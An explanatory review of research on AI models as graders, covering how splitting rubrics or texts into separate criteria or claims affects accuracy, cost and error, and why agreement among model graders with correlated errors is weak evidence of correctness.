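| Task | Grader | One call | One call, full budget | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research replication | Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| | Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Legal work | Haiku 4.5 | 0.338 | 0.381 | 0.436 |
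| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.559 | 0.591 | 0.622 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.655 |
| Clinical trials | Haiku 4.5 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.416 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.470 | 0.456 | 0.458 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 0.405 | – | 0.395 |

On the research replication, Sonnet with divided criteria beat a plain single call to Opus 4.6 and matched a single call with the full budget. On the legal work, it roughly matched a single call to Opus 4.8 with either budget. When Opus also graded with divided criteria, it beat Sonnet on both tasks.

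Dividing the questions helped Haiku on all three tasks, but Haiku never caught up with Sonnet, even when Sonnet graded everything in one call. On the clinical trials, it closed 58% of the gap between Haiku and single-call Sonnet. Haiku also matched Opus 4.8 there, but only because Opus agreed with the experts less than Sonnet did. The legal gains are less certain than those on the replication. Opus gained 0.027 over the full-budget call, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.052, and the intervals for the two weaker graders included zero.

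Some graders are too weak to check even one criterion at a time. Starace and colleagues tested several OpenAI models on single criteria using F1, which falls with both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.59, not far above the 0.49 from random verdicts. The stronger o3-mini scored 0.83 and o1 scored 0.84, but o3-mini cost about $66 per submission while o1 cost $830.

Grading one criterion at a time may also bring different graders' scores closer together. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had three models score the same responses. When each model judged the whole checklist at once without explaining its verdicts, the scores ranged from 55% to 80%. With one criterion per call and written reasoning, they ranged from 62% to 74%. Because the second setup also added written reasoning, we can't attribute the narrower range to the lower load alone.

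In another test by Pan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 wrote out its reasoning both when it graded the whole checklist at once and when it graded one criterion per call. Grading one criterion per call raised its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria, from 70% to 82%. This probably overstates the usual benefit, because the researchers built the test from criteria on which models had disagreed when judging whole checklists, and took many of the correct answers from models that rejudged those criteria one at a time.

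### Groups of 32 and the cost of rereading

Giving a grader fewer criteria per call does not always help. When Akinwande and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 on the submission with 116 criteria, groups of 32 reached a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for one criterion per call and 0.70 for all 116 together. Groups of 32 also used 50,524 input tokens, about one twenty-third of the 1,155,404 used with one criterion per call.

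The saving comes from sending the submission fewer times. If a submission has E tokens, each of K criteria has c tokens, and each call covers up to m criteria, the total input is roughly

T = ⌈K/m⌉ × E + K × c

where ⌈K/m⌉ is the number of calls, rounded up. The reported totals fit a submission of about 9,900 tokens, including instructions, and about 95 tokens per criterion.

| Criteria per call | Calls | Approximate input tokens |
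|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 1,155,000 |
| 4 | 29 | 297,000 |
| 32 | 4 | 51,000 |
| 116 | 1 | 21,000 |

At the prices used earlier, Claude Haiku 5.5 could read the submission 116 times, once per check, for about 12 cents of input, less than the 17 cents for a single call to Claude Fable 5.2. Grouping the checks into four calls would reduce Haiku's input cost to half a cent.

The saving in tokens is more certain than the gain in accuracy. With all 116 criteria in one call, Sonnet's kappa was 0.70 in this test but 0.55 in another on the same submission, so results vary between tests by about as much as they differ between groups of 32 and single criteria. Moderate-sized groups could still improve accuracy, because related criteria can clarify one another. Starace and colleagues' grader judges only one criterion per call, but they show it the preceding criteria for context.

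The best group size also depends on the grader and the task. On the clinical trials, Haiku 4.5's kappa rose with every reduction in the number of questions per call, from 0.321 with eight to 0.416 with one. On a sample of 16 PaperBench criteria, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.772 when it graded them all in one call and 0.650 when it graded them in groups of four.

Starace and colleagues tried to save money by merging criteria, so that the grader gave one score to a whole branch of the rubric. On one submission this cut the cost tenfold and left the total score almost unchanged, but they also saw cases where it worked badly. Each merged verdict covers several requirements, so the grader again has to make some of the broader judgments that the rubric had split up.

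A small loss of accuracy may be acceptable when grades are used to train a model. *MatrixReward* (2026) compared models trained on verdicts from separate grader calls with models trained on verdicts from a single call. Returning all the verdicts for a pair of responses in one call used 74% fewer tokens, and the trained model's average score across four benchmarks fell only from 63.02 to 62.23.

### Long records and easy checks

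Five criteria can be too many for one call when the evidence is long. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' verdicts with human labels when the models judged one to five criteria per call. On research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, adding criteria had small and mixed effects. On records of coding agents' work, averaging 49,400 tokens, every model did worse with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points. To judge one criterion in such a record, a grader may have to trace a series of edits, failures and repairs, and the evidence for the next criterion may be in a different part of the record.

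Akinwande and colleagues describe the chance of catching an unmet criterion as

P(catch) = r × f(b/n) × h(n)

Here r is the chance that the evidence can reveal the failure, b is the budget for the call and n is its decision load. The function f rises with the budget per verdict, while h stays near 1 until the load exceeds the grader's capacity and then falls. Dividing the criteria raises h only if the load exceeded that capacity, and it can't help if the evidence is missing.

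The researchers tested the formula by having Haiku 4.5 check multiplications. With 16 tokens per verdict, kappa fell from 0.645 to 0.516 as the load rose from 8 to 32. With the load fixed at 8, raising the budget to 128 tokens per verdict increased kappa to 0.839. The formula explained 91% of the variation, but this is weak support because they fitted about six adjustable values to twelve results. In a similar test, a larger budget and an instruction to work step by step gave a perfect kappa even with 64 multiplications in one call, so splitting them across calls was unnecessary.

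Dividing the work also made almost no difference on easy fact checks. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 compared statements from short biographies with the subjects' Wikipedia articles. Grading 30 statements in groups of four changed kappa by no more than 0.01 relative to the full-budget call.

Opus 4.8 could judge 64 separate code changes at once by reading each one directly. A single call with the full budget reached an AUC of 0.812, where AUC is the chance that a grader rates a randomly chosen faulty change as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. Dividing the changes among four calls lowered the AUC to 0.757. On the clinical trials, dividing the questions also left Opus 0.053 below its full-budget result.

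Other strong models have handled long lists of criteria for financial reports. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) put each report's full set of about 100 criteria into one prompt. A model gave the same verdict in all three runs on 91% of the criteria. Separately, the majority verdicts of three strong models matched those of three financial analysts with a kappa of 0.81. The study didn't test splitting the criteria across prompts, so the models might have done even better with shorter lists. Rao and Callison-Burch did compare grading one criterion at a time with grading whole rubrics, using three budget models, and their main conclusions were the same either way.

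## What is lost when a text is split into separate claims?

In claim extraction, the grader usually sees one claim and some evidence without the text the claim came from, whereas a grader given one part of a rubric still sees the whole submission. If the list of claims is wrong, even a good grader can give the wrong score. Recent models make few serious extraction errors, but splitting a text into claims still improves verdicts only under some conditions, and it can make a strong grader less accurate.

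### From a text to a score

Systems of this kind usually work in five steps. The table shows what each step does to the last sentence of the orbiter reply, "As a result, the spacecraft reached Mars at a higher altitude than planned". The splitter is the model that writes the claims.

| Step | What happens to the sentence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text | The splitter separates the claim about altitude from the claim that the units caused it | It drops, invents or distorts a claim |
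| Make each claim stand alone | "The spacecraft" becomes "Mars Climate Orbiter" | The claim names the wrong spacecraft, or none |
| Find evidence | A search returns passages about the orbiter's approach to Mars | The passages concern another mission or omit the altitude |
| Judge each claim | A grader compares the claim with the passages | It misreads them or relies on its memory |
| Combine the verdicts | A formula turns the verdicts into one score | A trivial claim counts as much as a decisive one |

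Most of these systems descend from FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FACTSCORE* to grade biographies written by AI models. A single verdict on a long text was too crude, they argued, because even a single sentence can be partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported ones. FActScore therefore splits a text y into a list of claims A(y) and calculates the share that a chosen source C supports:

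f(y) = (number of claims in A(y) that C supports) / (number of claims in A(y))

A model's FActScore is the share of claims in a response that the source supports, averaged over all the prompts the model answered. In the original study, an AI model drafted the claims, then annotators revised them and checked them against Wikipedia, for about $4 per biography. ChatGPT scored 58% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 72%.

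The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. It also doesn't count omissions, just as claim checking didn't count them in the orbiter reply.

No single method has replaced FActScore, and researchers still used its splitting prompt in 2026, but later systems changed particular parts of it. SAFE checks claims with Google searches instead of Wikipedia. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and CORE keeps only those that are distinct and informative. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, dropped the equal weights. Their system checks veterinary advice against the excerpts it cites, and a model rates each claim from 1 to 5 for the harm it could do if it were wrong. With w as that rating and v as 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an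 unsupported one, the score is

S = 1 − Σ w^2.426 (1 − v) / Σ w^2.426

The exponent gives claims rated 5 half the total weight when all five ratings are equally common. Suppose an answer contains a drug dose rated 5 and three minor claims rated 1, and the excerpts support only the minor claims. FActScore would give the answer 75%, while this formula would give it 6%.

### Six kinds of splitting error

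In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) examined cases in which a grader judged a whole text correctly but got it wrong after the text was split. They found splits that left out context or logical relationships, used vague references, broke the text into too many pieces, or changed its meaning. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) illustrate several of these faults with a deliberately inaccurate sentence about the mathematician Charles Babbage. The table uses the same sentence.

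| Error | Text | What the splitter writes |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | "The spacecraft reached Mars at a higher altitude than planned." | The same words, with no spacecraft named |
| Changed meaning | "NASA planned for the orbiter to pass 226 km above Mars." | "The orbiter passed 226 km above Mars." |
| Omitted content | "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." | Only "Babbage was a mathematician." |
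| Invented content | The same sentence | An extra claim, "Babbage was an engineer." |
| Wrong granularity | The same sentence | "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic." |
| Lost link | "The orbiter was lost in September 1999, which led NASA to launch Mars Polar Lander." | "The orbiter was lost in September 1999" and "NASA launched Mars Polar Lander." |

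Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, so the complete split scores 50%, with two true claims and two false ones. The split that keeps only "mathematician" scores 100%. The coarse split scores 0%, because each half contains something false. Adding "Babbage was an engineer", which is true but isn't in the sentence, raises the complete split's score to 60%. A grader that judged every claim correctly would still return these four different scores. Splitting too finely also distorts the result, because trivial claims such as "Babbage was a person" are nearly always true and raise the average.

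The sentence about Mars Polar Lander is false for a different reason. The loss of the orbiter can't have led to the lander's launch, because NASA launched the lander on 3 January 1999 and lost the orbiter on 23 September that year. But both extracted claims are true, so a perfect grader with perfect evidence would give the sentence 100%. The splitter could preserve the link as a third claim, "The loss of the orbiter led NASA to launch Mars Polar Lander". To reject that claim, the grader would need the dates of both events, but a search might return only general accounts of the two failed missions.

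Wanner and colleagues applied several splitting methods to the same biographies, which 12 models had written about 500 people, and found that the biographies' FActScores changed with the method. They compared the methods by counting how many of the extracted claims the original sentences supported. The average ranged from 20.0 supported claims per biography to 42.3 for their own method, which breaks sentences into single properties and relations. A higher count can mean that a method covers more of the text, but repeating claims also raises the count.

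### How often splitters make mistakes

Recent error rates for splitting text into claims are fairly low. Kartáč and colleagues inspected Gemini 3 Flash's splits of 120 segments of veterinary answers, most of them about a sentence long. They found problems in 11, or 9%, which is consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 16%. Five splits slightly changed the meaning, three didn't fully separate the claims, two left a reference unresolved, and one produced uninformative claims. None invented or omitted anything. When they corrected the 11 splits by hand and graded them again, the scores of those segments changed by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over all 120 segments, the change was 0.006.

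*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) measures the share of names, dates and numbers in a text that still appear somewhere in the list of claims. Before any repairs, the share was 94–100% on two of its sets of texts but as low as 82% on news. A perfect score doesn't mean that every claim can be understood on its own. In one of the paper's examples, a splitter turns a sentence about Einstein's work and his Nobel Prize into two claims, the second of which begins with "He". Einstein's name counts as kept because it appears in the first claim, but a grader that sees only the second can't tell who won the prize.

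A splitter can also write good claims but leave others out. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) tested three prompts for splitting three-sentence passages with Llama 3.1 70B. The prompt with the highest-quality claims (4.69 out of 5) missed an average of 0.25 relevant claims per passage, while the prompt with the lowest-quality claims (4.58) missed 0.06. Wright and colleagues chose the prompt with the highest-quality claims because their study of diversity could tolerate gaps. Someone looking for errors might prefer the one that missed fewer claims, because a grader can reject a badly worded claim but can't judge a missing one. These figures come from a model's ratings of 6,000 samples, which correlated only moderately with human ratings, so the small difference in quality is less certain than the difference in coverage.

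Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off between FActScore and VeriScore. FActScore more often split texts too finely, while VeriScore more often left out context. Given a passage about the Su-57 fighter aircraft, VeriScore dropped a sentence about what the aircraft's success would depend on. FActScore kept the sentence but produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which doesn't identify the aircraft or what the factor affects.

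People and models also disagree about where one claim ends and the next begins. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared ChatGPT's splits with human ones and found different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences (24%). ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 of them and fewer in 18. These differences are not necessarily errors, since a sentence can have more than one reasonable split.

### Accuracy gained and noise added

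Splitting a text can reveal errors that a grader would otherwise miss. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a summary that says airlines blame their troubles on weather and labour problems, but experts disagree. In the original interview, the expert accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labour one. The summary seems accurate as a whole, but the mistake is obvious in the separate claim that experts reject the weather excuse.

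Yet splitting brought no consistent gain when the same study tested it on ten datasets. The graders checked statements, some written by AI, against documents, and a statement passed only if the document supported every claim in it. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while its cost rose from $107 to $212. Among seven small specialised graders, the changes in accuracy ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 3.3.

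The study's best small grader, a model with 770 million parameters, reached 74.7% accuracy without splitting, at a cost of $0.24. It had been trained to check several facts at once. The researchers had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact in a statement depended on two sentences, then removed one so that the document no longer supported the whole statement. After this training, splitting lowered the model's accuracy to 73.3%. With the right training, a weak grader can therefore nearly match a strong one on this task without splitting.

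Hu and colleagues tried to explain why earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions. They tested three splitting methods on short statements from Wikipedia and on ChatGPT's replies to factual questions. The graders were AlignScore (355 million parameters), MiniCheck (the 7-billion-parameter version) and GPT-4o-mini. The table shows their balanced accuracy in per cent. The WiCE splitter comes from the creators of the Wikipedia dataset.

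| Texts | Grader | Unsplit | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia statements | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| | MiniCheck 7B | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT replies | MiniCheck 7B | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

FActScore produced the most claims on both sets and did the most damage to the stronger grader. Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off with two formulas:

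accuracy without splitting = A(k_o) × (1 − e_r)

accuracy with splitting = A(k_d) × (1 − E_d) × (1 − E_r)

Here A(k) is the grader's accuracy on a text of complexity k, which is k_o for the original text and k_d for the simpler claims. The chance of an error in finding evidence is e_r for one search and E_r for all the searches that the claims require. E_d is the chance of an error in splitting the text. Splitting helps if the grader's gain in accuracy on the simpler claims outweighs the additional errors.

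Suppose search errors spoil 5% of verdicts on whole texts, and search and splitting errors together spoil 15% of verdicts on split texts. If a weak grader's accuracy rises from 70% on whole texts to 90% on separate claims, its overall accuracy after these errors rises from 66.5% to 76.5%. If a strong grader's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, its overall accuracy falls from 85.5% to 80.8%. With these error rates, a grader that is more than 89.5% accurate on whole texts can't benefit from splitting, even if it judges every separate claim correctly.

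These rates are invented, because Hu and colleagues didn't measure the noise terms. They did test one prediction of the formula by building texts of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat's replies and having GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of claims never exceeded the number of sentences, whereas FActScore usually extracts several claims from each sentence.

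### When the evidence fits each claim

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) controlled the evidence more closely in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They took rumours posted on Twitter during five news events and kept those complex enough to contain several facts. A model using FActScore's method split 399 of these into 1,169 claims, which people checked. The evidence came from news articles published within about two days of the events, so the graders couldn't use later reporting.

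Three doctoral students labelled each extracted claim true, false or unverified and marked the fewest sentences that justified the label. All three labelled the same 300 claims, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.81. Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false. The researchers left out rumours that remained unverified.

After each claim, the grader received either all the evidence for the rumour (the repeated condition) or only the sentences that the students had marked for that claim (the matched condition). The verdicts on the separate claims came from the students, from Qwen3-14B, or from a graph neural network, a smaller model trained to connect tweets with news articles, or they were left out. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false rumours, which was 0.564 without splitting.

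| Verdicts on separate claims | Repeated evidence | Matched evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| None | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.434 | 0.596 |
| Predicted by the graph network | 0.442 | 0.584 |

When the verdicts were correct, splitting brought a statistically significant improvement only with matched evidence. When the verdicts were missing, splitting with matched evidence gave a lower macro-F1 than no splitting, but a slightly higher balanced accuracy (0.622 against 0.607). Predicted verdicts combined with repeated evidence gave the worst results. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps when the evidence fits each claim and the verdicts are reliable.

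The gain with correct verdicts is an upper limit, because the grader received both the verdicts and evidence that people had chosen to justify them. Even then, macro-F1 reached only 0.627, which suggests that combining the verdicts was difficult too. A language model made the final decision, and the researchers didn't compare it with a fixed rule. The gains with predicted verdicts are uncertain, because those runs seem to have used a smaller test set. For the graph network with matched evidence, the standard deviation across runs was 0.12, six times its advantage over the unsplit result. A typical automatic system would lack hand-picked evidence. It might search separately for each claim, which would match evidence to claims better than repeating all the evidence for every claim, but less well than a person could.

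The kind of error in the predicted verdicts may also matter. The graph network labelled 35% of the claims unverified, compared with 16% for Qwen, and it identified only 4% of the false claims, compared with 31%. Yet the final results were almost the same. Akhter and colleagues argue that labelling uncertain claims "unverified" does less harm than giving confident wrong verdicts. This is plausible, but two predictors with such variable results are weak evidence for it.

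Only one dataset had matched evidence, so on two others Akhter and colleagues could test only repeated evidence without verdicts. Macro-F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on claims from many subjects, but only from 0.737 to 0.725 on claims about COVID-19. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) also found that splitting numerical claims into yes/no questions lowered accuracy. Some questions concerned side issues and led the model's reasoning away from the main fact. Sampling several lines of reasoning about the whole claim already covered its different aspects, so the questions added little.

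### Repairing the list of claims

A simple repair is to compare each extracted claim with the original text and discard any that the text doesn't support. This would remove "Babbage was an engineer", even though it's true, and the claim that the orbiter passed 226 km above Mars. But it can't restore missing content, and both claims about Mars Polar Lander would pass. Filters that remove unimportant or unverifiable claims can also create omissions. Kartáč and colleagues avoided such filters because they might remove a medical claim that needed checking.

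Splitters can preserve more context if they are given more of the text. Kartáč and colleagues give theirs everything from the last heading up to the segment it is splitting, which may be why they found only two unresolved references in 120 segments. In *MiniCheck*, rewriting statements to make sense on their own didn't raise any tested grader's average accuracy, though it changed between 11% and 57% of the statements, depending on the dataset. Those graders already had the relevant documents. A system that has to search for evidence probably benefits more from the rewriting, because a search for "the spacecraft" could return results about almost any mission.

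Links between claims need separate treatment. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) tell the splitter to list relationships such as cause, time and comparison before it writes the claims. They didn't test the splitter without this step, so the step's effect is unknown. As another safeguard, the grader could check each original sentence as well as its parts. This would add one call per sentence and give the grader a chance to detect that the lander's launch came before the orbiter's loss.

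A model can also review the list of claims after a text is split. In Hu and colleagues' test on ChatGPT's replies, GPT-4o identified errors in FActScore's claims and the splitter revised them, which raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0%. Accuracy without splitting was 65.3%, so most of the gain recovered accuracy that splitting had lost. VeriScore's claims needed less repair, and revising them raised accuracy only from 67.3% to 68.3%.

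Tran and colleagues show that such reviews can introduce new errors. A model that rewrites its own list may split one compound claim but create another. Fixed grammatical rules reduce this risk. Tran and colleagues prove that their rules never increase the number of compound claims and always finish, as long as the program analysing the grammar makes no mistakes. In practice, the rules removed between 47% and 100% of compound claims. But they can't check whether a claim has kept its original meaning.

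Training can also teach a splitter how finely to divide a text. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that fixed rules work badly when texts vary in how many facts they contain, and presents DyDecomp, a system trained to decide when to split. DyDecomp can split too little. When Magomere and colleagues tested it, it produced only 1.66 claims per text on average. On long replies from Bing Chat, it led to the right verdict for 94% of supported replies but only 8% of unsupported ones, perhaps because a search based on a whole reply seldom finds evidence against one detail.

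Magomere and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to split texts by imitating examples from a 405-billion-parameter one. They then rewarded it for claims that led to correct verdicts and met a quality checklist. The trained model's macro-F1 averaged 71.8% over six sets of texts, compared with 69.2% for the same model without training and 71.1% for the larger model. A small model can therefore replace a large one as the splitter as well as the grader. Rewarding correct verdicts alone worked less well. The splitter wrote fewer, broader claims, and its macro-F1 on ChatGPT's replies fell below that of the untrained model.

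Their main comparison doesn't include unsplit texts. In a similar setup, Hu and colleagues used the same MiniCheck grader on the same ChatGPT replies without splitting them, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 56.8%. With the trained splitter, it reached 56.4%. A better splitter may have removed the harm of splitting these replies without making it more accurate than grading them whole.

### Do weak graders gain more?

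Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weaker graders and harms stronger ones. On the Wikipedia statements, splitting with FActScore raised AlignScore's balanced accuracy by 2.1 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 8.9. They cite an earlier study in which splitting helped ChatGPT and harmed GPT-4. But on ChatGPT's replies, splitting with VeriScore raised the accuracy of both MiniCheck and the stronger GPT-4o-mini by about 2 points. The effect of splitting seems to depend as much on the splitter as on the grader.

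In *MiniCheck*, the two least accurate graders lost the most from splitting, 3.3 and 1.9 points, while the next two gained about a point each. A very weak grader may not be able to judge even a simple claim, and when every claim has to pass, splitting gives it more chances to reject a good statement by mistake. Kartáč and colleagues also found large differences between models on single claims. Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, correlated with veterinary experts at 0.72, close to the 0.75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other open models of similar size reached only 0.45 and 0.40.

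In that study, strong graders gained at least as much from splitting as weak ones did. GPT-5.6 Sol's segment scores correlated with the experts' at 0.33 without splitting and 0.73 with it, while Gemma's correlated at 0.48 without it and 0.70 with it. The comparison is biased towards splitting, because the experts judged only separate claims, and the researchers calculated the experts' segment scores from those verdicts using the system's own formula.

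Splitting rarely made a weak grader as accurate as a strong one. AlignScore's best result on the Wikipedia statements was 56.9%, against 80.0% for MiniCheck without splitting. A weak grader can still produce a more accurate overall score, as Min and colleagues found when they automated FActScore. Llama 7B, combined with a test of how likely each claim's wording was, came within 1.4 points of the human score for one model's biographies and 0.4 points for another's. ChatGPT missed by 5.1 and 6.8 points, although it judged single claims more accurately. ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, which raised its overall score, while Llama's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections largely cancelled out. On PerplexityAI's biographies, ChatGPT came closer to the human score, missing by 0.8 points while Llama missed by 9.9.

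## Do graders that agree also grade correctly?

Some studies report only how well model graders agree with one another, because comparing them is faster and cheaper than collecting expert labels. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a benchmark based on Brazilian magistrate exams. The benchmark's model graders agreed almost perfectly, but its creators published no comparison with human graders.

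Such agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if the graders make different mistakes. Take two graders that are each right on 80% of yes/no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. They agree on 68% of questions, and 94% of those shared verdicts are right. If the errors have a correlation r and each grader has accuracy a, then

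P(both right) = a² + r × a(1 − a)

P(both wrong) = (1 − a)² + r × a(1 − a)

| Correlation between errors | Questions on which the graders agree | Shared verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 82% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

Each grader is right 80% of the time in every row. As the correlation rises, the graders agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Someone who saw them agree on 84% of questions and assumed independent errors would estimate their accuracy at 91%.

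Comparing a grader with itself gives a result close to the last row. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B score 300 replies three times each. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the replies and Qwen for 92.3%, but their average scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.275 and 0.340. The human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among them does not explain the low correlations. On a 0 to 100 scale, Llama scored the replies an average of 23 points too high.

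### How alike are different models' mistakes?

Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rates were 42% and 13%.

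More accurate models had more similar errors. According to the researchers' regression for the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from the same company would share about 62% of their wrong answers. Two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would share about 74%. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

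The questions may explain part of this overlap. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and some answer keys are wrong. If two models both give the right answer to a question with a wrong key, they count as sharing an error. Such cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors of accurate models than of less accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a measure in the form of kappa. Its chance term is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies, so two models don't seem alike just because both are usually right. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to other developers' models of about the same accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

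Goel and colleagues also had nine graders mark free-form answers from 39 models without a reference answer. Every grader gave higher scores to models that resembled it. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and score was 0.60 to 0.65 for graders with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for those with 70 billion or more. A correct reference would probably reduce this effect, because the grader would no longer have to rely on beliefs it shares with the model it is grading.

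Models also have no answer to consult when they make forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while errors among human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for the effective number of checks, three forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

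### Clearer criteria and the match with experts

Graders often disagree because they interpret a criterion differently, so rewriting the criterion is an obvious remedy. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether this also brings graders' judgments closer to people's. Five graders from three companies applied a rubric to a small set of development examples, and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the criteria on which they disagreed most. It received the disputed examples and the graders' reasons, but no human labels.

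Any edit that adds detail or examples might raise agreement, so as a control, Han and Kim had the same model rewrite an equal number of criteria chosen at random from the rest of the rubric. They fixed nine main comparisons in advance and decided to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The table shows the results, with intervals in brackets, for news summaries from SummEval, medical conversations from HealthBench, and chatbot replies from Topical-Chat.

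| Dataset | Change in alpha from the original rubric | Difference in alpha from random edits | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Topical-Chat | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

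On the summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the graders (alpha) from 0.577 to 0.646, while random edits left it almost unchanged. Agreement with the experts' ratings, measured by Kendall's tau, did not detectably change. An editor given only the graders' disagreements can choose one interpretation of a criterion, but it has no information about which one the experts used.

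Neither of the other datasets showed a clear effect. Agreement with physicians fell on HealthBench, but the drop was no longer statistically significant after correction for the nine tests. Han and Kim edited only 5 of the 34 HealthBench criteria, and those 5 applied to 15% of the items, so even a large improvement on those items would have changed the overall result only slightly.

Clearer criteria may still have had a small effect on accuracy for SummEval. The interval allows for a small gain or a small loss, and Han and Kim did not test for equivalence. Their main comparison with people also used the average of the five graders' scores, which cancels some of the differences between graders. The edits could have brought individual graders closer to the experts without changing that average much. Still, anyone who used alpha to choose a rubric for the summaries would have picked the edited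 version and gained no measurable accuracy.

### Closer to one another than to people

Rao and Callison-Burch wanted to know whether the classifier Jev, which works very differently from a language model, also makes different mistakes. They compared it with three budget language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on nine sets of human-graded texts. They later added a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider. Depending on the setup, the language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the classifiers.

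Jev was a good substitute for the budget models. In 27 comparisons with one criterion per call, it was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. The other 19 showed no significant difference, though 11 of those were too imprecise to show that the graders were about equally accurate.

The next table shows weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones, for Jev and the three language models. It covers the seven sets in which people mostly used scales with several levels.

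| Texts | Between graders | Graders with human labels | One human rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot turns (FED) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in Topical-Chat | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
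| Replies in PersonaChat | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

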